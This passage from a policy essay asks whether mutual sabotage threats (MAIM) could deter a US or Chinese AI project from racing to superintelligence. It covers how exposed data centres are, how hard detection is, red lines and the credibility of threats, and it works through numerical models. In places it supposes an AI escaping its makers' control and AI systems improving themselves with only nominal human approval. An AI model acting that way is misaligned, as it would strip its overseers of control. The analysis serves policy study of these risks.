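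The sites may not be independent, either, since data centers that share software, a chip design or a power grid can fail together. In the extreme case, where all ten share one weakness, the probability of disabling all of them rises to 0.9, with a 0.1 probability of disabling none. A project that knew of a shared weakness could reduce its exposure by using more varied equipment.

### Delay or denial?

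David Abecassis argues in an essay for MIRI that sabotage delays an AI project without denying its owner the result. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference before training ended. They could then restart, or return to a copy saved before the damage. Destroying enough of the hardware is also difficult. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. AI hardware is harder to attack this way because it may vary in type and be spread across several sites and operators, who could respond by turning off the power.

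As a second illustration, suppose the leader is seven months ahead and an attack delays it by three months. It would still be four months ahead. If the leader never fixed the weaknesses and never retaliated against the follower's project, a second similar attack would leave it one month ahead and a third would put it two months behind.

The first delay looks even smaller if AI recursively speeds up its own development. By the formula used earlier, a seven-month lead with a tenfold speedup equals 70 months of progress at the old pace. If the attack cuts the lead by three months, the leader is still ahead by the equivalent of 40 months. Although the attack has done real damage, the follower may be just as helpless as before.

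After an attack, restoring a saved copy might take hours or days, but replacing a destroyed site would take much longer. The largest data centers go "from empty land to operational in under two years", according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. An American project that had to wait for replacement buildings could lose its whole lead of four to nine months. The dispute between MIRI and the defenders of MAIM is therefore largely about whether the project could move its work elsewhere.

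A disabled American project could probably move to other computing clusters. America's biggest technology companies will spend some $670 billion on clusters in 2026, according to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026). Little of this capacity is idle, and the head of one Amazon partner company told Haranas that people don't realize how scarce computing capacity is. But a developer could take chips away from paying customers, and a government that believed its survival was at stake could order other companies to give up theirs. Moving would be expensive and slow, particularly for a large training run, but would take much less than two years.

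Defenders of MAIM can reply that delay is useful. Hendrycks and Khoja want to forestall a destabilizing project only "for some years", until governments can set up a more stable, verifiable arrangement. A rival that gains six months can use them to negotiate, catch up or attack again. This is a fair defense of sabotage as a policy, but it does less to show that the threat would deter, because a state that expects to lose only some time still has a strong reason to go ahead.

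Developers' distrust of their own models is a more serious problem. Abecassis himself concedes that developers might not notice the damage immediately, and a saved copy is useful only if they know that it predates the sabotage. A company that discovers one corrupted model has to work out when the sabotage began and which other models it affected. This is harder during a recursion, because a damaged model may already have designed its successor. The company might have to discard months of work that was in fact sound. Such an attack could set the company back much further than the direct damage would, but only after the company discovered it.

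Hendrycks and Khoja point out that protection is also expensive, and the cost of digging supports their point for the most expensive measures. Storing a copy of a model in a second secure place costs very little by comparison and defeats some of the simplest attacks. Developers will presumably take the cheap precautions first, leaving rivals with attacks that are harder, more visible or more violent.

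### Is the exposure mutual?

China has far less computing power to lose than the United States. Epoch AI's November 2026 report *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* estimates that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. The five largest planned sites in Epoch AI's ranking are all in the United States. They range from an expanded Colossus 2, at 1,531 megawatts in 2027, to Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, at 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

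This makes a Chinese project more exposed than an American one in most respects. Losing a site does more damage to a country with fewer chips, and American export controls would slow the replacement of those chips. China does have one protection that the United States mostly lacks, because its companies publish many of their models for anyone to download and nobody can destroy all the copies. Those models would survive an attack, but a recursion would still need the chips.

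The imbalance works against MAIM because the United States, which is ahead, is both the country that a deterrent would most need to restrain and the one that could best absorb an attack. It may also become harder to stop. Epoch AI estimates that only one American site had passed a thousand megawatts by November 2026, and that at least five should be well past that by the end of 2028. An attacker will have to hit more sites as more become able to support a leading project. The best argument that these projects are exposed is that they are concentrated in a few enormous buildings, and that concentration may be at its peak around now.

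American companies can lose some of this advantage by building abroad. A leading AI project in the Gulf would be within reach of drones, as Amazon's data centers were, and an attack there might be less likely to start a general war than an attack on one in Indiana.

Despite its superiority, the United States may not know how it would stop a Chinese project. *Superpowers and AGI* (August 2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, recommended an exercise to test "when and how" the United States might intervene to keep China from developing human-level AI. It also recommended preparing to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China developed it first. The government may have secret plans, but the proposed exercise suggests that analysts close to it consider the question unsettled.

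AI is changing the cyber balance by helping both attackers and defenders find flaws in software. Much of that work is coding whose results a computer can check, the kind of task at which METR found models strongest. A developer owns its code, so it can search for flaws first and repair them, but an attacker needs only one that the developer missed. Since the strongest models are American and some are unreleased, American developers can probably search their own systems with better tools than Chinese attackers have, and American attackers have better tools to use against China. If China stole these models, the gap would narrow.

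AI won't help defenders equally everywhere. A company can repair its own software in hours, but the equipment that controls power and cooling often belongs to someone else and may stay in service for decades with little attention. As AI systems do more of a company's research, more of them need access to its code and training runs, which gives an intruder more places to interfere. AI's overall effect on the leading projects' security is uncertain, but a state planning an attack can be less sure than before that a weakness it found last year will still be there.

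Sabotage deterrence is least mutual in Russia's case. Its AI sector is weak, so a threat to disable Russian AI projects would give Moscow little reason to hold back. But Russia could threaten other countries' projects with its capable hackers, long-range missiles and nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country in this position might even prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. The United States and China would have to deter such an attack by threatening something other than Russian AI.

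## Could each power tell when a rival's project had become dangerous?

A state that can disable a rival's AI project still has to decide when to do it. In a nuclear standoff, the trigger is a missile launch, which satellites can detect within minutes. Under MAIM, the trigger is a research program's progress, most of which happens inside a company's computers. For deterrence to work, a rival has to notice that progress in time to stop it, and the racing state has to expect the rival to do so. A government that thinks it can start an intelligence recursion unnoticed will think a successful attack is unlikely, however fragile its data centers are.

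Restraint also has to be visible, because a state gains no safety by holding back if its rival can't tell and attacks anyway. In his essay for MIRI, David Abecassis sets three conditions for a usable red line: nobody can do the dangerous thing without crossing it, the other side can monitor it, and the two sides can communicate clearly about where it is. He considers the lack of such a line the main weakness of MAIM.

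### Four obstacles to watching a rival

Jason Ross Arnold developed this objection at length in AI Frontiers in August 2025. He thinks that what a state can observe is a poor measure of progress, that progress may come too quickly, that the work goes on in too many places, and that spying on it may itself start a conflict.

Most of what a state can observe of a rival's AI project is chips, computing power and data centers. Arnold argues that new algorithms, new model architectures and more efficient ways of learning from data may matter just as much, and an outsider may see none of them. An observer who counts only hardware can therefore overestimate or underestimate a rival's progress. American analysts might see China stockpile advanced chips and conclude that it was surging ahead, when it was preparing a national cloud service. Or they might miss a powerful new architecture and not react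 at all.

Arnold's example is R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek developed it with considerably less money and much less infrastructure than leading American models required, and its developers partly credited better algorithms. He quotes The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, which reported that senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations "professed to have been surprised", as did many leading AI developers. The Cipher Brief took this as a sign that American intelligence agencies had given no warning.

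That inference is plausible but indirect, since an agency may know more than its government acts on. The difference matters little for MAIM, because leaders can't threaten a project they don't know about. R1 was also easier to detect than the projects MAIM is meant to deter. DeepSeek published the model and wanted people to notice it, while a government seeking dominance would probably keep its best model to itself.

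But R1 did not put China ahead. In November 2026 Dan Wang wrote in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* that American laboratories lead by six to nine months and that the United States has roughly seven times as much computing capacity. Hardware has therefore been a fair guide to which country was ahead over the past two years. But a government deciding whether to attack needs to know about the next few months, and hardware gave little indication of what one company was about to release.

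Arnold worries that a breakthrough might be over before anyone had identified it. He cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of a "fast takeoff", which would last minutes, hours or days. No government could collect intelligence, confirm it and agree on an attack in that time. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months to years for a recursion to produce superintelligence. The evidence from 2026 favors them so far, since METR found that the pace of Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, which is far from an explosion. But even a recursion that takes months leaves little time to react. If analysts need three months to detect and confirm it and leaders need another month to decide, a project moving at ten times the old pace will have made 40 months' worth of progress by then.

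Delaney points out that a takeoff could be too slow for MAIM as well as too fast. China may not see a very fast takeoff coming, but if progress is too slow, the United States may never get a decisive lead, which gives China less reason to attack. Delaney thinks a takeoff lasting months to years would probably give China time to notice and respond.

Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories working on frontier models, each with some of its work decentralized, and several more in allied European countries. *Superintelligence Strategy* leaves the problem of dispersed development to AI-assisted verification in "the far future", when development may need fewer or less concentrated computers. Arnold objects that these tools don't exist yet and may arrive only after AI has passed the critical thresholds. *Against racing to AGI* also expects better algorithms, better hardware and distributed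 training to eventually make big data centers unnecessary for advancing the frontier. That has not happened yet, and the largest sites are still growing quickly.

A state can fill some of these gaps by spying, but the access that reveals a rival's progress may also let the spy steal the work. The victim can't easily tell which the spy is after. Arnold recalls that the United States and the Soviet Union tacitly gave each other some leeway to spy, but that botched missions still brought them close to dangerous escalation. A state may also feed its rival's spies false information. China, for example, might pretend to be less advanced than it is to avoid sabotage.

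Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make any race to superintelligence more dangerous, with or without MAIM. This is a fair reply to anyone who blames MAIM for the danger. It doesn't support the claim that a deterrent already exists, because Hendrycks and Khoja also accept that poor visibility could plausibly lead states to escalate early or by mistake.

### A red line that nobody visibly crosses

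A government with a perfect view of a rival's laboratory might still not know when to act. Strategists use the term "salami slicing" for advancing towards a forbidden goal in steps so small that none seems to justify a response. Abecassis thinks AI development lends itself to this, as do Wildeford and Delaney. It can happen without a plan, since each new model can do a little more of the research than the last. Claude's share of the research at Anthropic, for instance, rose steeply during 2026 with no obvious point at which a rival should have objected.

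In 2024 an international group of scientists proposed a firmer limit: AI systems should not improve themselves or one another without explicit human approval and assistance. But *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) notes that the criteria for meaningful human approval remain unclear. An engineer could approve a thousand changes a day without reading them, and the company could still truthfully report that a human had approved them all. A foreign government would struggle to show that the engineer hadn't read them.

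Abecassis adds that the "breakout" distance, the gap between acceptable use and a decisive advantage, may be very short. A company could have a fleet of AI agents write ordinary software one day and do AI research the next, in the same building and on the same chips. Drawing the line earlier, at the ability to do AI research, would rule out a great deal of ordinary progress, because a model that is better at programming is probably also better at AI research. A foreign government would have to judge from outside both what a model can do and how it is being used. Even developers can't reliably predict how good their next model will be, and they can extend its abilities after training by giving it better tools.

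Hendrycks and Khoja reply that red lines need not be exact, since laws constrain people with terms as loose as "reasonable", though they accept that a threshold as vague as "AGI" would not shape a rival's expectations. Delaney gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO countries. Nobody has specified exactly what a Russian jet must do before a NATO country shoots it down, yet Russia would probably be more aggressive if it knew that nobody would ever fire. But both sides can see the jet, so Russia is uncertain only about the response. Under MAIM, a state may also doubt that its rival can see what the state is doing, and then it has less reason to care where the rival draws the line.

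They also argue that if talks have failed, low-level sabotage can show a rival which AI work won't be tolerated. Delaney likewise expects that China would begin with cyberattacks and small-scale sabotage, which would leave time to negotiate. This is a stronger reply because it requires no agreement in advance. But it works only if the attacker has noticed something to object to and the victim can tell what it was. A company that has just bought new chips, changed its training method and handed more research to its models won't easily work out which of these prompted the attack.

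### Threats that need transparency first

*Superintelligence Strategy* also says that a state can use the threat of maiming a rival's project to demand inspections, so that it need not rely on espionage alone to see what the rival is doing. Abecassis thinks this is circular. The threat is supposed to apply when a rival crosses a red line, but without inspections the state can't tell whether the rival has crossed it.

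In Hendrycks and Khoja's account, deterrence begins with what each state can find out and attack on its own, and later develops into international verification. As inspections improve, states can agree on more precise limits, including limits on work that falls well short of a recursion.

States can already see large data centers, so a state could threaten a rival's largest site unless the rival admitted inspectors. But most large data centers also do ordinary business, and MAIM is attractive largely because it would leave ordinary AI alone. Abecassis suggests that a state could instead threaten things with no clear link to dangerous AI, but he calls this seemingly unprecedented and expects states to resist it as blackmail. He would rather draw the red line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centers. Rivals could monitor this far more easily,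 but they would be forbidding much more than an intelligence recursion and would have to give up or delay some of the benefits of advanced AI.

### An illustration of false alarms

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the quality of intelligence matters. Suppose that there is a 2 percent chance that a rival has crossed the line. If it has, the state's intelligence service raises an alarm 80 percent of the time. If it hasn't, the service raises a false alarm 5 percent of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an alarm is right is

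(0.02 × 0.80) / (0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 0.25.

Out of 1,000 such situations, the rival has crossed the line in 20, and the service catches 16 of them. It also raises 49 false alarms in the other 980. About one in four alarms (16 of 65) is correct, so a government that attacked at every alarm would usually be attacking a rival that had not crossed the line.

Different kinds of improvement change the result by very different amounts:

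| Situation | Alarms that are right | Crossings missed |
|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 25% | 20% |
| Detection rises to 95% | 28% | 5% |
| False-alarm rate falls to 1% | 62% | 20% |
| Two independent sources must agree | 84% | 36% |
| Original figures, but a 20% prior chance | 80% | 20% |

Detecting a larger share of real crossings barely makes alarms more reliable, because most of the false alarms remain. Cutting the false-alarm rate helps much more. Requiring confirmation from a second, equally accurate source helps most if its errors are independent, but in practice the same chip purchase or deception might mislead both sources. The government would also miss more than a third of real crossings, because both sources would have to detect them.

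The last row is more encouraging for MAIM, because the same alarm is more likely to be correct as AI advances and a crossing becomes more likely. But a government that watches continuously has more chances to be wrong. If it made an assessment every month with a 5 percent false-alarm rate, and the errors were independent, it would have about a 46 percent chance of at least one false alarm in a year about a rival that never crossed the line.

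Missed crossings weaken the deterrent. The state in the earlier example would hold back only if it put the chance of a successful attack above about 91 percent. With 80 percent detection, that chance can't exceed 80 percent, even if the rival responds to every alarm and its attacks never fail. If the rival waits for two such sources to agree, the limit falls to 64 percent. Waiting for agreement makes a mistaken attack less likely, but it also makes the racing state more likely to complete a recursion without being attacked.

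### What outsiders can see in 2026

Defenders of MAIM are mostly right that large sites are visible. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its researchers use satellite images to estimate the computers inside. They count the cooling units and fans to estimate how much power the site can use, then use estimates of which companies own which chips to infer the number and type of chips. Based on manufacturers' specifications, the cooling estimate could be off by a factor of two, but in the two cases where Epoch AI obtained the true cooling capacity, its estimates were nearly perfect.

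The method also works in China. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) describe three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings. They excluded one zone from their estimate because it had far fewer cooling towers than powerful AI chips would need. Buildings elsewhere on the campus seemed to be in use, as suggested by what looked like water vapor above a cooling tower and by colored "ghosts" around the fans, a sign of movement. They estimated operational capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000. The top of that range is nearly four times the bottom, so the estimate is precise enough to distinguish a large site from a small one but not to show how advanced a project is.

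Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in 2024 that the number of chips, their type and their power consumption are hard to determine from satellite images, according to the Federation of American Scientists' report *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. The federation accepts that satellites can't see chips indoors, but finds the images useful for rough estimates of capacity and for checking company announcements against what has been built.

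National totals are harder to establish. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports that published estimates of China's data center capacity differ by a factor of 15. Its own count is over 24,000 megawatts across more than 1,000 facilities. For AI computing, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* compares two estimates. One adds up the supply of chips and reaches about 2.7 million H100-equivalents, while the other estimates how much computing China's AI work requires and reaches about 2.8 million. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because the writer of the second estimate already knew the first and admits to a good deal of guesswork. The supply estimate also includes smuggled chips and Western cloud services, and satellite photographs of China would not show computing that Chinese companies rent abroad.

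Smaller sites can escape notice. Epoch AI estimates that by December 3 its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, though the true share could plausibly be from 30 to 79 percent. Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious cooling fans outside, yet one can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. Intelligence agencies presumably do better, since they have their own satellites and can intercept communications. A major power probably knows roughly how much computing its rival has and would be unlikely to miss a new thousand-megawatt site.

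It is much harder to know how capable a rival's best model is. Sarah Kreps, a contributor to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), writes that AI has no visible indicators comparable to missile counts, because progress lies in datasets, private code and private computing clusters. She therefore thinks the long, ambiguous period before human-level AI is more dangerous than its arrival. Outsiders can test the models that companies release, but this shows only the minimum that the companies' best models can do. For example, Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that only trusted testers would initially get its strongest abilities in that area.

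A more important case followed in December, when Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had described in detail two attacks, one on a proposed signature scheme and one on a weakened version of a common cipher, neither of which affected any system in use. A foreign analyst who relied on publications would have known about the July results, but not about the more serious ones until the US government and the companies chose to reveal them.

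Even the disclosure was hard to interpret. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) reports that on December 2 the National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat", but that it and two other agencies said in a joint statement the same day that they had found no immediate and widespread threat. Without the dates, outsiders can't tell how long the secret lasted or how quickly the models were improving. Foreign spies may have learned more. The secret came out partly because people need to know about a weakness to replace the affected encryption. A government that wanted to use such a discovery against a rival would have no reason to announce it.

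Intent is even harder to observe. Epoch AI often can't establish who uses a site or how much of it they use. Its *Google Omaha* estimates a Nebraska site at 199,000 H100-equivalents, but marks the user, Google DeepMind, as "speculative". Knowing the user would not reveal intent, because the same chips can serve customers or run a recursion. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who contributed to the same volume as Kreps, argue that civilian and military uses of AI are so closely integrated that verifying limits would mean intruding on both economic and military secrets.

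A government that wants to know what a rival's chips are doing therefore needs a source inside the company or access to its network. Arnold thinks this is easier for China than for the United States, because American laboratories have lax security and American counterintelligence faces more legal restrictions, while China's leading companies have close ties to their government. Americans can learn something about the abilities of Chinese models from the many that China publishes, but little about any secret project. If Arnold is right, this imbalance helps MAIM somewhat, because the American projects are the ones closest to a recursion. But China would have to interpret what it saw correctly, and Delaney notes that influential people there are more skeptical than Americans that the current kind of AI model will lead to superintelligence.

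## Would the threat to attack be believed?

A government that could cripple a rival's AI project, and had good evidence that the project had become dangerous, would still have to decide to attack. If the project is American or Chinese, that means attacking a country with nuclear weapons. The government's willingness to do so depends on what it expects to happen afterwards, and deterrence depends on how willing the rival thinks it is.

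### The attacker has reasons to hold back

Wildeford and Delaney think the biggest problem with the threat's credibility is that the racing state can threaten to retaliate for sabotage, and the would-be saboteur may then be the one that backs off. They cite the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, a statement of American nuclear policy from Donald Trump's first term, which they read as declaring that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. China would then risk nuclear war by hacking an American AI project, and would risk it even more by firing missiles at a data center. Its leaders might prefer the risks of American superintelligence.

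The review supports this only in part. It reserved nuclear weapons for "extreme circumstances", which could include "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks", such as those on civilian infrastructure. Many readers took that to cover cyberattacks, but a spoiled training run at one company is much less serious than a national blackout. The Biden administration's 2022 review also left room for a nuclear response to a narrow range of very grave non-nuclear attacks. Neither review says whether an attack on an AI project would count, and both come from earlier administrations. An American threat to start a nuclear war over a few buildings would also be hard to believe. A threat to retaliate in kind, against Chinese data centers or power plants, is much more believable and may be enough to make Beijing hesitate.

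The racing state has other ways to discourage an attack. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller of RAND sorts them into three groups: making attacks look likely to fail, threatening to punish them, and offering the rival something better than attacking, such as transparency or shared technology. He warns that it is hard to threaten punishment convincingly when the attack is limited or deniable. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) favor making the American AI industry resilient, which would discourage attacks without slowing the country's own progress.

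Some invented numbers show how demanding the attacker's decision is. Suppose that a Chinese leader thinks American domination would be half as bad as nuclear war, and that an attack has a 60 percent chance of stopping the American project. If one alarm in four is right, as in the earlier illustration, attacking makes sense only if it raises the chance of nuclear war by less than

0.25 × 0.60 × 0.50 = 7.5 percentage points.

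If 84 percent of alarms are right, the limit rises to about 25 points. A leader who thinks domination would be as bad as nuclear war would accept twice as much risk in each case. Better intelligence therefore increases willingness to attack as much as greater fear of the rival does.

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI who contributed to that volume, thinks fear could overcome these doubts. If a state believed that a rival's AI was about to neutralize its nuclear deterrent, the pressure to strike first "even with incomplete information, could become overwhelming". He adds that the Cold War powers had years to work out their ideas about deterrence and set up channels of communication, while AI could change the strategic situation within weeks or months. This is a good argument that leaders might become willing to attack in a crisis, but it gives less reason to think that they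 are willing now or that anyone expects them to be.

### Is losing a project worse than giving it up?

Even a threat that everybody believed might not persuade the racing state to stop. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) raised this objection days after the MAIM paper came out. According to the argument discussed earlier, giving up a program leaves a state about as badly off as losing it to an attack, so the state may as well race and hope that no attack comes.

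The earlier calculation used a single probability that a rival would attack and succeed. Separating the two makes the objection exact. Let

- *V* be the value of winning the race;
- *R* be the value of restraint, meaning what the state has if it holds back;
- *q* be the chance, in the racing state's own estimate, that a rival attacks;
- *s* be the chance that an attack stops the project, which leaves the racing state at *R*;
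- *C* be the added cost of being attacked, whether or not the attack stops the project.

A state that races ends up with *R* if a rival attacks successfully, which has probability *qs*, and with *V* otherwise. It also pays *C* whenever a rival attacks. On average, racing is worth (1 − *qs*)*V* + *qsR* − *qC*. The threat deters racing only if this is less than *R*, which is the same as

*qC* > (1 − *qs*)(*V* − *R*).

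The left side is the state's expected loss from being attacked, and the right side is its expected gain from racing, allowing for the chance that a rival stops it. Suppose *V* is 100, *R* is 20 and *C* is 40. If *q* is 0.5 and *s* is 0.6, the left side is 20 and the right side is 56, so the state races. If both probabilities are 0.9, the left side is 36 and the right side is 15.2, so it holds back.

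Rehman and his colleagues in effect assume that *C* is zero. The left side is then also zero, so even an attack that was certain to happen and succeed would leave the state merely indifferent.

With the same *V* and *R*, the table gives the lowest value of *q* that would deter racing.

| Added cost of being attacked (*C*) | Attack works 60% of the time | Attack works 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
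| 0 | Never deters | Never deters |
| 10 | Never deters | 98% |
| 40 | 91% | 71% |
| 80 | 63% | 53% |
| 160 | 38% | 34% |

When *C* is 40, an attack that works half the time or less can't deter at all, even if the racing state is sure it will come. Poor detection makes deterrence harder. If the rival's intelligence service catches only 80 percent of crossings, then in the 71 percent case the racing state must expect the rival to attack in response to nearly nine out of ten of those it catches. Few governments have been that predictable about starting a conflict with a nuclear power.

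Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a state can give up just its riskiest methods, which amounts to raising *R*. If *R* is 60 instead of 20, and *C* is still 40, the threat of an attack that works 60 percent of the time deters once *q* passes about 63 percent, down from 91. This makes the reply strong, but *R* will be high only if the state trusts its rival to hold back too. A state that expects to be overtaken while it sticks to safe methods will put a low value on restraint. Delaney thinks that if China were worried enough to attack, it would probably also agree to limit its own AI. Delaney also expects that the United States would escalate if China sabotaged American projects while racing ahead with its own.

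They also argue that no state would pursue dominance "at all costs" if it foresaw a series of ever harsher responses. In effect, they are claiming that *C* is large. It could be, but most of what MAIM threatens is damage to the AI project itself, which the drop from *V* to *R* already counts. In an essay for MIRI, David Abecassis says a threat must outweigh the potential gains from defying it, and he gives Taiwan as a contrasting example. The United States hints at both military intervention and severe economic harm if China invades, so China could suffer far more than a failed invasion. Nobody has publicly threatened a comparable response to an intelligence recursion.

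### Wasted money and lost control

A state that races and fails has also wasted money. If *W* is what it spent on the race and can't recover, a successful attack also costs it *W*, which adds *qsW* to the left side of the condition. In the first example, a *W* of 20 raises the left side from 20 to 26, still far short of 56. *W* includes only the buildings the attack destroys and spending that makes sense solely as part of a race. It is probably modest compared with what companies spend on AI, because they would build most of their data centers anyway to serve customers.

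Protection is a different kind of cost because the racing state has to pay for guards, spare sites and tighter computer security whether or not anyone attacks, so the expense directly lowers the value of winning. The state buys protection to reduce *s*. Hendrycks and Khoja emphasize the expense, while Frelinger and Mueller emphasize the benefit.

The danger of losing control of the AI could matter more than either. Suppose a successful project has a 10 percent chance of producing an AI that escapes its makers' control, and that this outcome is worth −100, as bad as winning is good. The average value of completing the project falls from 100 to 80. When *C* is 40 and an attack works 60 percent of the time, the *q* needed to deter racing falls from 91 to 79 percent. If the chance of losing control is 40 percent, the average value falls to 20, the same as the state gets by holding back, so it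 has no reason to race even if nobody threatens it.

A government that held back for that reason would be acting from caution, though an outsider might think a rival had deterred it. The effect also depends on what the government believes about the risk. Leaders who think their engineers can control anything they build will use the full 100 in the calculation, and they are the leaders a deterrent most needs to restrain.

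### Mild attacks and severe ones

So far the model has treated all attacks alike. Delaney lists six things that China might do to an American project, and thinks their likelihood falls greatly from the mildest to the most extreme. The mildest are cyberattacks and untraceable sabotage, such as paying American criminals to cut fiber-optic cables. Frequent assassinations of leading researchers and conventional missile strikes are more extreme. The most extreme are small nuclear strikes on AI sites and a nuclear explosion high above the United States, whose electromagnetic pulse would wreck electronics across much of the country and set AI back by years. China has also promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first.

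The attacks a rival would be most willing to carry out deter the least. Suppose *V* and *R* are the same as before, and the racing state thinks a covert cyberattack has an 80 percent chance of happening, a 30 percent chance of working if it does, and an added cost of 5. The left side of the condition is then 4 and the right side is 60.8. A missile strike might have a 90 percent chance of working and an added cost of 200, but if the racing state thinks there is only a 10 percent chance of one, the left side is 20 and the right side is 72.8. The left side is far below the right in both cases, so neither threat would deter the racing state.

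Defenders of MAIM can point out that an attack might lead to a general war, which would raise *C* far above 200. At a 10 percent chance of attack, *C* would have to exceed 728, about nine times what the state hopes to gain by racing. A nuclear war could well be that bad. A small chance of a very large disaster can therefore deter a state even when a deliberate attack seems unlikely. But the attacker would suffer in the same war, and the more it fears one, the less likely it is to attack. The racing state can see this and will lower its estimate of *q*.

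An attacker might get around the problem by starting with something mild and then escalating. Delaney thinks this could show the United States that China was serious. American officials might otherwise assume it was bluffing, because China has issued many "final warnings" that came to little. Each step would raise the racing state's estimate of *q* for the next one. But the attacker would take the first step only after deterrence had failed to prevent a bid, even if later steps persuaded the racing state to give up.

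States face a similar choice about whether to attack secretly. A deniable attack is safer, so a state should be more willing to carry one out, but the victim can't give in to the attacker's demands if it doesn't know who attacked.

### A hair trigger

The three RAND researchers also warned that MAIM could become dangerous if governments adopted it. Because neither side would know when the other's AI had reached the critical point, each would watch the other with "an intensity verging on paranoia". They thought the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

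With the earlier problem of false alarms added to the model, a threat reliable enough to deter is also likely to lead to an accidental attack. To deter a state with much to gain, the rival has to make *q* very high, so it must be ready to attack on the first credible sign of danger, which may be a false alarm.

In 2026, Mazarr added a reason to attack early. If a state reaches superintelligence before its rival strikes, it may be able to prevent the strike. A rival that foresees this won't want to wait until the danger is obvious.

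Hendrycks and Khoja reject the charge that threatening sabotage is "unilateral and coercive". They argue that the bid for total dominance is what's coercive, and that the threat is a form of self-defense. That may justify the threat, but it doesn't make it believable. A frightened government might strike too early with or without MAIM, but a policy of threatening to strike would add to the danger unless it came with the talks and inspections that Hendrycks and Khoja recommend.

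The RAND criticisms are in some tension. Mazarr says that the threat "just isn't credible", yet a balance can have a hair trigger only if somebody might attack. Both claims can hold if credibility changes over time. A Chinese threat to bomb Indiana over a training run would sound like a bluff in calm conditions but might not in the middle of a war over Taiwan, as Delaney also allows. MAIM could then be absent for years and appear suddenly during a crisis, when the two governments had the least time to agree on what they would tolerate.

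### Would the leader attack the follower?

MAIM is supposed to work mainly by letting the state that is behind restrain the state that is ahead. RAND's most direct study of the question, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), suggests that the state that is ahead is more likely to attack. Burdette and Demelash analysed what makes preventive attacks more or less likely in three scenarios. They judged that the probability of war was low in absolute terms, but that states were relatively more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on human-level AI than to prevent one. The later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps both findings.

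The newsletter Import AI quotes the study's four factors: the kind of shift in power a state expects, how well preventive action would work, how much the state would lose by taking it, and how inevitable the state thinks conflict with its rival is. The risk of preventive action is highest when leaders expect human-level AI to bring explosive economic growth and a decisive military advantage, especially if they also think the change will be fast and the first country to get there will keep its lead.

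The leader might be more likely to attack than a follower. A leader that already has human-level AI knows that it is possible and can see what it does, while a follower would be attacking on the basis of a forecast. The leader may also have better weapons, particularly cyberweapons, and less to fear from retaliation. If so, Chinese leaders have reason to believe the threat of an American attack on a Chinese project that is about to catch up. Such a threat would protect an American bid for dominance, which MAIM is meant to prevent.

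American analysts have begun to discuss such an attack openly. *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an entry in an OECD database, says the August report from CNAS, the Washington think tank, suggests military strikes to keep China from reaching human-level AI first. The report's executive summary is more guarded, and the only step it recommends on intervention is the exercise mentioned earlier. A think tank can't make threats on a government's behalf, but Chinese officials who read the report may still come to think an American attack is more likely.

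How likely leaders are to attack depends heavily on what they believe about AI. *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, an essay from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, argues that human-level AI would run into many of the same obstacles that make decisive victory in a major war difficult. If policymakers agree, it concludes, preventive conflict over AI "should be unlikely". RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* ("Geopolitical risks in a race to artificial general intelligence") finds that uncertainty about the size and timing of the danger could make the pressure to act especially strong, or could discourage leaders from taking great risks.

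### What the leader might promise

A rival has less reason to attack if it believes that the winner of the AI race would leave it alone. In *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), Liam Patell and Oliver Guest consider whether the United States could make a promise to do so believable. They note that writers on preventive conflict differ enormously about how likely it is, with Hendrycks and colleagues at the high extreme and Burdette's work at the low one. Patell and Guest take no firm position, but think governments could decide that saving their own sovereignty is worth risking nuclear war.

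They point out that an adversary would feel fully threatened only if it believed three things: that AI can bring a decisive strategic advantage, that the United States is on course to get one, and that the United States would want to use that advantage to destroy the adversary's independence. If the adversary gave each of these an even chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, it would put the chance of the worst outcome at one in eight. That may be too low to justify a war, and American reassurance would have to lower it only slightly to make a difference.

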